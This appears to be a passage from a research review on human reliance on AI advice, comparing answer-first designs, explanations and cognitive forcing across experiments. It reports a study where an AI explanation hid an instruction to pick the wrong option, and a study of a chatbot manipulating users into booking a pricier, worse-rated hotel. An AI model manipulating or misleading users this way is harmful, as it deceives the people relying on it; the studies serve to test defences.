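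The AI put a red flag on any finding with a confidence score of at least 60%. Findings just above and just below this cutoff should look much the same on an X-ray. Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 48% of the findings just above the cutoff and 20% of those just below it, a jump of 28 percentage points. Among radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI, the jump was 15 points. The flag itself evidently influenced radiologists, but less so when they had already committed to an answer. The difference between the groups came mostly from findings that weren't urgent. For critical findings, the order made little difference to how often radiologists agreed with a flag.

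Answering first may protect people by leaving the AI with little effect on their decisions. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, or 5% of the diagnoses that differed from it. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. Surprisingly, they spent no more time on each X-ray.

A larger experiment supports the protective effect more clearly. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge classroom scenarios either before or after reading an AI's recommendation. They chose both a teaching plan and the reason for it. Both groups gave a first answer and then a final one, so the answer-first group's advantage didn't come just from having a second chance. Half the recommendations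 contained a deliberate error in professional-sounding prose.

When the recommendation was misleading, answering before seeing it raised the odds of a correct final answer by 91% (95% interval 41% to 159%). For example, if 40% of answers were correct when people saw the recommendation first, 56% would be correct when they answered first. When the recommendation was good, answering first lowered the odds by 18%, which could be due to chance (interval from a 40% reduction to a 13% increase). If 80% of answers were correct with the recommendation first, that interval would correspond to about 71% to 82% correct with answering first, so a sizeable drop in accuracy is still possible. The recommendations in Yan's experiment were written advice without feature bars.

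In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one version of the task had people answer first and showed the AI's advice only if it contradicted their answer. People followed the advice less in this version, but their overall performance did not differ significantly from the version that always showed it. When the AI was wrong, people's first answers were right 74% of the time. They kept 84% of those right answers, so the advice lowered their accuracy to about 62%. When the AI was right, their first answers were right 89% of the time, and they corrected more than half of their mistakes, which raised their accuracy to about 96%.

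The answer-first design can also fail if the AI receives the person's answer before giving its own. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of clinicians working with a language model, some clinicians entered their own assessment before the model gave a second opinion. The model was told to analyse the case independently first, but transcripts suggested that the clinician's answer influenced it anyway. A model that scores loans from a fixed list of features avoids this problem, because the officer's opinion isn't on the list.

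### Reading the explanation after answering

Committing to an answer first does not necessarily make people read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They answered before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw the importance of each feature as highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a written description.

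Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's output in 45% of cases. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on.

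When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Bar charts and written descriptions made switching much more likely than no explanation did, though the estimates were very imprecise. The written descriptions seem to have persuaded people whether or not the AI was right. Among participants with no previous experience of AI, those who read the descriptions switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

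Spillner and colleagues had planned a different study and explored these patterns after seeing the data. Still, theirs is one of the few experiments that had people answer first and included a group that saw suggestions without explanations. It found no sign that feature-based explanations work much better once people have their own answer. The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which showed the suggestion before the explanation, also found no gain in accuracy from the explanation.

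### When extra effort doesn't help

Forcing people to think for themselves first may work less well on longer tasks. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a document, then wrote a reply with an AI's help. Those who had to write their own reply first used less of the AI's text, but the quality of their replies still fell when that text contained hallucinations (made-up statements).

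*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings for people talking to a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example into choosing a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. Without a warning, people went along with the chatbot 72% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 54%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63%, which was not significantly different from either of the others. The study had only 150 people across five groups, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Writing the response may have taken attention that people needed for the conversation, but the researchers didn't measure this.

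The same paper cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which forcing did not reduce the influence of a biased AI. This experiment is closer to the nutrition experiment than the chatbot study is, and its result weakens the case for assuming that forcing will work in any new setting.

### Showing less

A designer can also leave out part of the AI's output instead of delaying it. When Gajos and Mamykina showed an explanation without a suggestion, people learned from it and made better decisions while it was on screen. They achieved 42% of the possible improvement, compared with 16% for facts where they had no help. A second sample of participants gave similar results. People high in need for cognition learned more from this design than others did (39% of the possible improvement, compared with 26%).

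The AI in that experiment was always right, so it is unknown whether people would catch more errors this way. The method also suits facts about food better than feature bars. A loan officer who sees +22.5 for debt and −7.5 for income can work out that the score is 15 points above average, and can probably guess the AI's suggestion even if the word "decline" is hidden.

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried showing only part of an explanation, hoping people would think about the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with the suggestion alone, but full explanations reduced it more.

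This result favours giving people all the help at once, at least on tasks like these. People can check a path or a spelling directly, as in the maze experiments, and an incomplete explanation presumably leaves them more to check. The studies included a group that saw only the suggestions, so the benefit can be attributed to the explanations. De Jong and colleagues also found that people high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations, whereas Cau and Spano found such people no more accurate on loan requests.

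A third option is to show the suggestion immediately and the explanation only on request, whereas the on-request design in the nutrition experiment hid both until people asked. This option would spare people explanations they don't want, but some would never ask for one. Raees and Papangelis cite research on whether curious people use such explanations differently. Spillner and colleagues' reading times suggest that people would ask mainly when the AI disagreed with them. An officer who had made the same mistake as the AI would find the suggestion obviously right and have no reason to ask for the explanation.
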